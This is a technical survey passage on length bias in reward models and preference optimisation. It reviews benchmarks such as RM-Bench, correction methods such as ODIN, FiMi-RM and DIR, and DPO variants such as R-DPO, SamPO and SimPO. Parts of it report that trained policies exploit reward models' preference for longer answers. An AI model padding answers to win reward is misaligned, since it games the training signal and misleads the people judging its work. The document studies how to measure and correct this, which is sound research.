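All of these regressions rely on an assumption about how much of a long answer's advantage is deserved. A benchmark for reward models can avoid this by pairing a correct answer with a longer wrong one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation 4.48. Replacing superposition with entanglement, which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by 0.01 to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised the score by 0.19 to 4.66.

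For most of the benchmark's prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct answer and a wrong one, often with only a subtle error. It then produced three versions of each: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting. In the chat questions, the correct answers averaged 40, 351 and 423 tokens, respectively. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three of them (Normal), the correct answer is more elaborate in three (Easy), and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three (Hard).

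These are accuracies from 2024:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork had the highest average of nearly 40 models but did worse than chance on the Hard pairs, and was right on only 28.4% of those in mathematics. The newer models in the third section did little better overall, at around 52%.

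The last two rows show that similar average accuracies can hide opposite biases. BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM does much better when the correct answer is the elaborate one, and SOLAR does better when it is the plain one. Hard accuracy reflects formatting bias as well as length bias, because only one of its three comparisons sets a concise answer against a longer one without adding formatting.

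Liu, Yao and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how policies behave after training. They compared four reward models with the policies trained on them using PPO. Policies had less style bias when their reward models had higher Hard accuracy in chat, but four policies are too few to show how reliable that link is.

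## How can a reward model be corrected for length?

A reward model's bonus for length usually starts with a skew in the preference data. A developer can change the data, change how the model learns from them, or adjust the finished model's scores. Preference labels don't show how much of a long answer's advantage was deserved, so every correction relies on an assumption about that amount.

### Changing the data

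Length balancing, the simplest change to the data, discards pairs, and it often failed in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues. Newer methods add pairs instead. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) took 50,000 pairs whose preferred answer was clearly longer and used GPT-4o-mini to edit the answers in two ways. One kind of edit changes the length but keeps the meaning, for example by adding or cutting filler. The other changes the content but keeps the length, for example by swapping in different information.

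Call the longer answer in a pair A and the shorter one B. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A reference reward model scores A and B. Suppose it prefers A.
2. The same model compares B with A′, a version of A cut to B's length, and makes several similar comparisons.
3. If its preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, the pair counts as length-biased. This happened with 47% of the pairs.
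4. For each biased pair, the new training data rank B above A′. They also rank A above A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model on about 412,000 such pairs. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. PPO produced answers 45% shorter with the corrected model than with the original, and the policy's length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 19.0% to 37.2%.

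These results are hard to reconcile. The corrected model's 49.3% is about what guessing between two answers would give, and it also scored only 50.6% on RewardBench. The new pairs seem to have removed a strong preference for length without leaving much ability to recognise quality, yet the policy improved a great deal.

The weak point is the label in step 4. Kim and colleagues assume that when two answers are equally long, the reference model's preference reflects their content. But the original annotator preferred A, and A′ has the same content as A. Ranking B above A′ therefore replaces the annotator's preference with a reward model's. This corrects the bias if the annotator preferred A for its length, but it introduces an error if A had better content and the reference model scored it too low.

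Edited pairs may also be a poor fit for the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that the model suits pairs whose answers meet a statistical independence condition, and warns that editing a rejected answer into a preferred one may violate it. Kim and colleagues edit in the other direction, from A to the worse A″, but their two answers depend on each other just as much.

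Robust reward model training (RRM) avoids rewriting by adding pairs that set an answer to the prompt against an answer to a different prompt. Length is a poor predictor of which answer should win in these pairs, so the reward model has to learn whether an answer fits the question. Kim and colleagues object that RRM never varies length while holding content fixed. Off-topic answers are also easy to reject, so these pairs may not help much with harder cases, where both answers fit the question and one is longer.

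### Changing the model

Another group of methods keeps the skewed data but has the reward model learn quality and length in separate parts, so the developer can discard the length part before training a policy.

Shen and colleagues train two reward models together. The main one has 7 billion parameters. The other, the "bias-only expert", has 560 million, learns at a higher rate and reads text blurred by random noise. These handicaps should leave it able to pick up little beyond simple patterns such as length. Training multiplies the two outputs and fits the product to the preference labels:

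$$\hat r(x,y) \;\propto\; r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\cdot r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)$$

PPO then uses only the main reward model. In one set of runs, this lengthened answers by 14%, compared with 34% for ordinary PPO. Human judges compared the two policies and gave the one trained with the main reward model 57.5% of the points, counting a tie as half a point.

The small, bias-only expert learned a length bonus, since a policy trained on it alone produced answers about as long as those from ordinary PPO. But it also learned much more than length. When Shen and colleagues varied the experts' size, the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 66.7% as the models grew, whereas a model that had learned only length should gain little from being larger. Its accuracy also stayed within one point of the main expert's at every size.

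Fitting a combined score can't guarantee a clean split between the two experts. In the worked example from the third section, the data support a length bonus of 0.41 points. If the two experts' scores are added, their bonuses must sum to 0.41, but the fit is equally good whether the small expert contributes all of it or only half.

#### Two heads and a correlation penalty

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, add a term that decides the split. Their reward model is a single language model with two output layers, or heads, one for quality (*r*<sup>Q</sup>) and one for length (*r*<sup>L</sup>). The ranking loss applies to the sum of the two, and a second loss pushes them apart:

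$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^{Q}, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^{L}, \ell)$$

Here ρ is the correlation over a training batch and ℓ is the answer's length in tokens. The loss is lowest when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with it. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's score against its average length. The score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons, with wins and losses counted against the starting model. They compared the best score each method reached at a given length. ODIN did better than an ordinary reward model with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning method. It stayed ahead even when the ordinary model had a length penalty or a cap on rewards, and a more extensive search for good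 settings.

A batch mixes answers to many prompts, so the penalty acts on the correlation between score and length across all of them. As the vaccine example in the third section showed, a reward model can lower that correlation by shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, which leaves the pressure on the policy to write longer answers unchanged. A quality head could therefore show no correlation with length over the batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same question.

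#### A fitted curve

ODIN's penalty also measures only straight-line relationships. If scores rise up to 100 tokens and fall afterwards, their correlation with length can be zero while short answers still have a reason to grow. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore learn the shape of the bias first. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

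1. Train an ordinary reward model, bias included.
2. Train a small network to predict that model's scores from length alone. Its prediction, *r̂*, traces a curve of reward against length.
3. Continue training the reward model with the usual ranking loss plus |ρ(*r*, *r̂*)|, a penalty for scores that follow the curve. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the small network, so the curve keeps up with whatever bias remains.

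The curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly, so a fixed deduction per token would be too small for short answers or too large for long ones.

Correcting a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B raised the length-controlled win rate of best-of-8 selection from 68.3% to 72.6%. DPO on pairs labelled by the corrected model gave a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 58.6% for the uncorrected model, and shortened the average answer from 254 tokens to 174. Results with Gemma2-9B also improved.

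The small network's only input is length, so its curve includes any reward that longer answers deserved. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and question whether human preferences are independent of length.

#### Hiding which answer is longer

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and covers curved relationships as well as straight ones. Their method, DIR, aims for

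$$\max\; I(\text{predicted preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\, b)$$

where *b* records whether the preferred answer is the longer one, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Nobody can compute these quantities directly for a large model. The first term becomes the ordinary ranking loss. For the second, a small classifier tries to tell from the reward model's internal activations which answer is longer, and the reward model learns to make that harder. If the activations held no information about which answer is longer, the predicted preference couldn't depend on it either.

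The method only modestly reduced the pooled correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench, from 0.533 to 0.468, though this was the lowest of the methods tested. After PPO, a Llama 3.1 policy's answers on a set of hard prompts averaged 679 tokens, against 754 for the baseline, and an AI judge preferred them 54.3% of the time. The policy's average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, but about three-quarters of that gain came from one quiz dataset, TriviaQA.

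In a separate run, DIR raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, from 39.9% to 44.3%, while accuracy on the Easy pairs hardly changed. This is better evidence that the reward model itself improved, because shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount couldn't produce that result.

Erasing length from the activations is more drastic than stopping the score from depending on it. Fein and colleagues found that a reward model can represent length very clearly without giving it much weight. Erasing length may also remove features of good answers that usually come with it, such as worked examples.

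#### Letting the prompt decide

The last two methods in this group keep length in the model and make its effect depend on the request. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, use the same two heads as ODIN and the same correlation loss, but add a third head that reads only the prompt. It outputs a weight *w*(*x*) for the length score:

$$r(x,y) = r^{Q}(x,y) + w(x)\, r^{L}(x,y)$$

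The weight can be large for a question that requires a detailed answer and close to zero for one that requires only a fact. Bu and colleagues call the method adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). It learns the weight from the same preference labels as the rest of the model, so if annotators overvalue length on open-ended questions, the weight will reproduce that error.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, use requests that state a length. They noticed that fine-tuned models often disobey explicit length instructions, even though these models react strongly to length. With their training data and a modified Bradley-Terry model, they train the reward model to separate people's preferences about an answer's meaning from the length they asked for. The idea resembles the length-instruction fine-tuning of Yuan and colleagues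 and has a similar limit, since most users never say how long an answer should be.

### Adjusting a finished model

Retraining a reward model takes time, and many developers use one that somebody else trained. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, need only a batch of answers that the model has already scored. They treat each score as a sum of true quality and a bias that depends on length alone. To estimate the bias, they use local regression, which draws a smooth curve *f* through the scores by fitting a short line around each length and giving nearby answers the most influence. The corrected difference between two answers is

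$$\big[r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big] - \big[f(\ell_1) - f(\ell_2)\big]$$

Suppose a 400-character answer scores 2.0 and a 200-character answer scores 1.8. If the curve is at 1.5 for 400 characters and 1.1 for 200, the longer answer would be expected to lead by 0.4 points because of its length, but it leads by only 0.2. Subtracting 0.4 from 0.2 gives a corrected difference of −0.2, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

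Across 33 reward models, the correction raised the RewardBench score by 3.11 points on average, with larger changes for more biased models. It also raised the length-controlled win rates of DPO policies in all four combinations of reward model and policy that Huang and colleagues tried. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

The method makes two reasonable assumptions, that bias changes smoothly with length and that the batch contains enough answers at each length. It also makes a much stronger one, that average true quality is the same at every length. The experiments by Hu and colleagues, in which people strongly preferred detailed answers to concise ones, suggest that this is often false for everyday questions. When longer answers are better on average, the correction removes reward they deserve. The method also fits one curve to all prompts, so part of the curve's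 slope may come from differences between prompts rather than bias.

#### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues change the activations instead of the score. They take the average final-layer activation for verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for concise correct ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction **p** that stands for verbosity. For each new answer with activation **h**, they remove the part that lies along that direction before the model computes a score:

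$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The null-space projection can correct a length bias in either direction. DeBERTa favoured long answers, and the projection cut its pooled correlation with length on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised padded mathematics, and its correlation with length rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, as expected when a penalty is removed. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

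The within-prompt results, which matter more for training, were also encouraging. With 64 answers to each everyday prompt, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers improved for four of the five reward models. On school mathematics, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

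For the everyday prompts, Fein and colleagues fitted a new direction to similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. Verbosity may therefore not correspond to a single direction across tasks, and a developer would need new examples for each kind of use.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues applied the same procedure to stated confidence and measured the correlation between the confidence each reward model favoured and its accuracy. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing only half of the component kept it at 0.35.

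#### Fixing individual neurons

CIRM, a method from Shinoda and colleagues, adjusts the neurons they found to track length and four other surface features. It uses 500 benchmark examples to identify these neurons and find each one's median activation. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets those neurons to their medians, so their activations no longer vary with the answer's length or formatting.

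The correction had only a slight effect on length bias. FsfairX had been much less accurate when the better answer was shorter, and its accuracy on those pairs rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. However, labelling preference pairs with the corrected models helped DPO. With the GRM reward model, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, while its average answer length stayed almost the same. The gain probably came from the other features, or from something the neurons did besides encoding length.

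Stronger corrections had larger drawbacks in the same study. A simple deduction per character gave GRM a length-controlled win rate of 44.5% but lowered its raw win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. Local regression made FsfairX better on RM-Bench's Hard pairs but worse on the Easy ones.

CIRM assumes that a neuron whose activity tracks length does little else. It selects these neurons by searching over many settings on a small sample, which Shinoda and colleagues warn could overfit. The number selected ranged from about 21,500 in GRM to 1,900 in FsfairX, and that low count may explain why FsfairX changed so little.

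### Should a correction remove length everywhere?

Most of these methods treat any link between reward and length as an error, but Bu and colleagues argue that some of that link is legitimate, because people want detail for some questions and brevity for others. They contrast the open-ended request "Explain to me like I'm five" with the question "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?", which calls for a direct answer. To test this, they trained reward models on WebGPT, the dataset of answers to open-ended questions, and split the test pairs by whether the annotator had preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

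| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Policy's answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 261 |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 228 |

Balancing and ODIN got many more pairs right where the shorter response was preferred, but they lost even more accuracy on the other pairs. Bu and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress the effect of length even where it should count, and that ALBM handles this trade-off better.

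The split doesn't quite test that claim. Bu and colleagues call the first kind of pair "length-sensitive" and the second "length-neutral", but they sorted the pairs by which answer won rather than by what the prompt asked for. If a question needed one sentence and the longer answer won because it was correct, the pair still counts as length-sensitive. "Explain to me like I'm five" is also an awkward example, since someone who writes that may want a simple answer more than a long one.

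FiMi-RM's results show the same pattern, but Zhao and colleagues interpret it the opposite way. With Qwen, FiMi-RM's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on the remaining pairs, and barely changed overall. A model that always picked the longer answer would get every pair in the first group right, so accuracy there has to fall when a model stops relying on length. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that the correction removed something valuable.

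Overall accuracy is more useful evidence, and it is mixed. ALBM beat the ordinary reward model by one point on WebGPT and by nearly two on a dialogue dataset, but it fell slightly behind on technical questions and with both of the other base models that Bu and colleagues tried. ALBM beat ODIN in all of these tests.

The better support for a prompt-dependent approach comes from votes on four online forums, on subjects such as cooking, academic life and legal advice. The correlation between human ratings and answer length varied by forum. ALBM's dependence on length followed that variation more closely than the ordinary model's, which was high everywhere, or ODIN's, which was low. In Fronset's measurements, judges also favoured longer summaries but shorter translations, so a single bonus or deduction for every prompt can't fit both tasks.

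But a reward model doesn't need a length score to reward detail, because the detail is in the text it scores. Even an unbiased model's scores correlate with length when longer answers contain more useful advice, as with the bleach answers in the first section. Methods that push this correlation to zero, such as ODIN and FiMi-RM, therefore overcorrect when longer answers are better. Methods that compare versions of the same content at different lengths, as Kim and Fein and their colleagues do, target the bias itself, but they depend on good rewrites. ALBM also avoids the overcorrection, but it is riskier because its length score can reward padding on any prompt with a large weight.

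#### Did ODIN fail to replicate?

In the run by Bu and colleagues, GPT-4o preferred the ODIN policy's answer on 28% of prompts and the ordinary policy's on 31%. ALBM won 37% and lost 28%. The advantage that Chen and colleagues found for ODIN came from a different comparison. They trained many policies and compared the best scores at equal length, whereas Bu and colleagues compared one policy per method, at the same training step, with no control for length. ODIN's answers were 21% shorter than the ordinary policy's, and GPT-4o may favour longer ones. A near-tie with much shorter answers could count as a success by Chen and colleagues' standard.

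Kim and colleagues' result is harder to discount. They rebuilt ODIN on a 3-billion-parameter model, and its policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, below both the ordinary PPO policy (19.0%) and the starting model (17.0%). Yet when Zhao and colleagues ran ODIN on two newer models, it beat the ordinary reward model in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.1 points of length-controlled win rate. All three teams compared ODIN with their own method, and may have spent less effort tuning ODIN. The runs suggest a modest benefit that depends on the base model and settings.

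The table below compares the corrections. Its third column gives the percentage change in a policy's average answer length from training with the corrected reward model instead of an uncorrected one. The experiments used different models and prompts, so these percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

| Correction | What it needs | Change in answer length | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
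| Counterfactual pairs, Kim and colleagues | Rewritten answers and retraining | −45% | The reference model misjudges content |
| RRM | Answers to other prompts and retraining | – | Length still predicts which on-topic answer wins |
| Discarded expert, Shen and colleagues | A second, smaller model | −15% | The small expert learns quality as well |
| Two heads, *ODIN* | A second output head | −21% (run by Bu and colleagues) | Bias remains within prompts |
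| ALBM, Bu and colleagues | Two extra output heads | −13% | Annotators overvalued length |
| FiMi-RM, Zhao and colleagues | A small length-only network | −31% | Longer answers deserve higher scores |
| Response-conditioned model, Cai and colleagues | Additional training pairs | – | The user states no length |
| DIR, Li and colleagues | A longer-or-shorter classifier | −10% | Signs of quality disappear with length |
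| Local regression, Huang and colleagues | A batch of scored answers | – | Longer answers are better on average |
| Null-space projection, Fein and colleagues | Verbose and concise examples | – | The direction changes between tasks |
| CIRM, Shinoda and colleagues | 500 benchmark examples | −2% to 0% | The chosen neurons do other work |

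## Why does direct preference optimisation lengthen answers, and what reduces it?

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so it has no separate reward model to correct. Policies trained this way still write longer answers, and most remedies change the training loss.

### The reward inside the policy

DPO starts from the first section's formula for the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the following, where *Z(x)* is the constant that makes the policy's probabilities add up to one:

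$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. *Z(x)* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>), with the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in place of the best one. This is the **implicit reward**, *r<sub>θ</sub>*. Making the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss, where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one:

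$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the implicit reward into a sum over tokens:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose every token in a 100-token answer and a 300-token answer has a log-ratio of 0.01, so the policy makes each token about 1% more likely than the reference policy does. The implicit reward is then β for the short answer and 3β for the long one, even though the log-ratio per token is the same.

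The sum is correct. The policy now writes the short answer about 2.7 times as often as the reference policy would (e¹) and the long one about 20 times as often (e³), so the odds of the long answer relative to the short one have risen more than sevenfold. But the loss still permits length growth, because a policy can satisfy a preference for a long answer through tiny changes at each token.

Whether answers grow depends on which answers training makes more likely. All the log-ratios are zero at the start, so the loss initially favours neither length. If a 300-token answer is consistently the rejected one, its log-ratios may fall to −0.01 per token, for a total of −3β. Summing over tokens magnifies a trend in either direction, so we can't conclude from the sum alone that DPO favours long answers.

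### Answers twice as long as the data

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences, one covering conversations with an assistant and the other Reddit summaries. The preferred answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the conversations and 8% longer in the summaries, but the DPO policies' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β made them longer still. For the conversations, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

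Park and colleagues then compared the implicit reward with length. The two had little or no correlation on the training pairs. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own answers, a pooled correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68. They concluded that DPO exploits length on text unlike its training data, much as a policy can exploit a separate reward model.

But part of that contrast would appear even if the policy had no preference for length. The tokens a policy samples tend to be ones to which it gives a higher probability than the reference policy does, so their log-ratios average above zero and longer samples have larger totals. The doubling in answer length is firmer evidence because it far exceeds the skew in the labels, but it doesn't identify the cause.

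### Is the loss to blame, or the data?

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, blame the sum. They argue that DPO overestimates the reward of a long winner and underestimates that of a short one, so pairs with long winners contribute more to training. The gradient of the loss only partly supports this:

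$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here Δ is the winner's lead in implicit reward. A long winner adds more tokens to the bracket, but a larger lead makes σ(−Δ) smaller, so overestimating the reward weakens the update. The formula doesn't show which effect is stronger.

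Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, that DPO pushes hardest on long answers. Their reasoning is that the derivative of the loss with respect to an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, and long answers have tiny probabilities. But training adjusts the model's weights, and a given adjustment changes a tiny probability by a proportionally tiny amount. The two effects cancel, which is why the gradient above gives both answers the same coefficient with opposite signs.

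Lu and colleagues built two training sets from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. One set had 27,000 pairs in which the longer answer won, and the other had 27,000 in which the shorter one did. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each set, using DPO and their own method, SamPO. Before training, the model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
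|---|---|---|
| Longer answer always wins | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Shorter answer always wins | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Training with DPO on the pairs with short winners cut the score on one instruction-following test from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO avoided most of this drop, so the form of the loss affects how a policy responds to differences in length. But length also perfectly predicted the winner in each subset, and the DPO policy may have just learned that rule. The experiment doesn't show how much of the growth in answer length on ordinary data comes from the loss and how much from the labels.

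### Five ways to change the loss

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α points per token from the reward before they derive the loss. The result, called **R-DPO**, adds one term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\big]$$

When the longer answer wins, the added term already accounts for part of the win, so the policy learns less from that pair and more from pairs where the shorter answer wins.

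**SamPO** draws a random sample of tokens from the longer answer, as many as the shorter answer has, and leaves the others out of the sum:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{SamPO}} = \beta\sum_{t \in S_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t)} - \beta\sum_{t \in S_l} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t)}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

**LD-DPO**, from Liu and colleagues, keeps every token but discounts those beyond the shorter answer's length, *ℓ<sub>p</sub>*. It replaces an answer's log-probability with

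$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le \ell_p} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t > \ell_p} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This α is a fraction, unrelated to the penalty in R-DPO. The method is ordinary DPO when α is 1 and ignores the extra tokens when α is 0.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference policy and use the average log-probability per token. They also require the winner to lead by a margin γ:

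$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

**Length-normalised DPO** keeps the reference policy and changes only the sum, which it divides by the answer's length:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

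The next table shows the results of applying each method to the two answers from the example, with typical settings. β is 0.1 for the first four methods, 2 for SimPO and 5 for length-normalised DPO. The penalty in R-DPO is 0.005, the discount in LD-DPO is 0.5 and the margin in SimPO is 1. SimPO uses no log-ratios, so for SimPO we assume that both answers have the same average log-probability. The weight is the factor corresponding to σ(−Δ) in DPO's gradient, and the policy learns more from a pair with a higher weight.

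| Method | Long answer's lead | Weight if the long answer wins | Weight if the short answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| R-DPO | 0.2, plus 1.0 for length | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| SamPO | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LD-DPO | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| SimPO | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only R-DPO directly counteracts a preference for length in the labels. The other methods reduce or remove the advantage that a longer answer gets from having more tokens. With them, a policy can still learn to make the average token of a long answer more likely if the longer answer is preferred in most pairs.

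Dividing by length also changes the size of the gradient. With a β of 5, each token in the 300-token answer gets a coefficient of 5/300, or about 0.017, compared with 0.1 in ordinary DPO. A change in results after normalising could therefore come from smaller gradients.

### Shorter answers, but are they better?

Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, R-DPO's answers were much shorter than DPO's. Its win rate was slightly higher than DPO's in dialogue and slightly lower for summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, a similar win rate with shorter answers is a reasonable result.

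Among policies whose answers were about equally long, R-DPO with a small β improved the win rate by close to 20% in dialogue and 15% for summaries over ordinary DPO with a β of 0.5. The larger β had kept the ordinary policy close to the reference policy, while the R-DPO policy had moved much further from it. The length penalty makes it possible to use a small β without getting long answers, so the gain comes from the penalty and the smaller β together.

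Liu and colleagues tested all the methods except length-normalised DPO on six starting models. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 326 |
| DPO | 40.2% | 393 |
| R-DPO | 41.1% | 318 |
| SamPO | 40.8% | 368 |
| SimPO | 39.1% | 374 |
| LD-DPO | 44.0% | 308 |

LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on all six models. Its answers were within 13 tokens of R-DPO's on each, yet it led by 1.9 to 4.7 points, so brevity can't explain the difference. Keeping half of the information in the extra tokens may have helped. Tuning may have helped too, because Liu and colleagues tried ten discounts for LD-DPO but used a single penalty of 0.05 for R-DPO. When the winning answer is 200 tokens longer, that penalty adds 10 to its lead, and the policy learns almost nothing from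 the pair. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) searched for the best R-DPO penalty and chose 0.003.

Liu and colleagues also applied the discount to only one side of each pair. Discounting only preferred answers shortened the policy's output by 41 tokens, discounting only rejected ones shortened it by 42, and discounting both shortened it by 85. The way DPO lowers the probability of long rejected answers therefore seems to affect length as much as the way it raises the probability of long preferred ones.

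#### What does averaging contribute?

Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO and with DPO. SimPO's answers averaged 1,825 characters and had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, compared with 1,837 characters and 40.3% for DPO. Because the lengths are so close, SimPO's lead can't come from shorter answers. It could come from averaging, from dropping the reference policy or from the margin.

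In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues added these parts to DPO separately. Averaging alone shortened answers from 2,169 characters to 1,942 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3%, while the raw win rate stayed at about 42%. The margin alone lowered both win rates. They also searched for a new β when they added averaging, so the 2.4-point gain may not be due to averaging alone. Training time also mattered. SimPO led DPO by 10 points after one pass through the data, but by less than 5 after three passes and further tuning of both methods.

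SimPO has been less reliable elsewhere, beating DPO on only three of the six models that Liu and colleagues tried. When Lu and colleagues used SimPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the assistant conversations, its answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens. The policy wrote only "Sure!" where the preferred reply offered to send some links. GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO policy to the starting model 79% of the time, so a policy can overcorrect for length and still have a high win rate.

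Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared several methods for *Tülu 3*, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, and chose length-normalised DPO. Its average benchmark score ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 across six settings. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2 with the one setting they tried, and SimPO scored 51.8 and 52.9 with two. The 2.1-point lead of length-normalised DPO over ordinary DPO is weak evidence that normalising helped, because it compares the best of six settings with a single one. The normalised version's scores also varied by more than 10 points between settings, which is a good reason to tune it carefully.

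### Newer replications

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) repeated the comparison on MultiPref, with human labels and three training runs per method. Its own method adds a learned bonus to the score of any answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair. The bonus is used only to explain the labels, so that the policy learns less of the annotators' preference for length. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

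| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |
| BA-DPO (one bonus for all annotators) | 341 | 344 |
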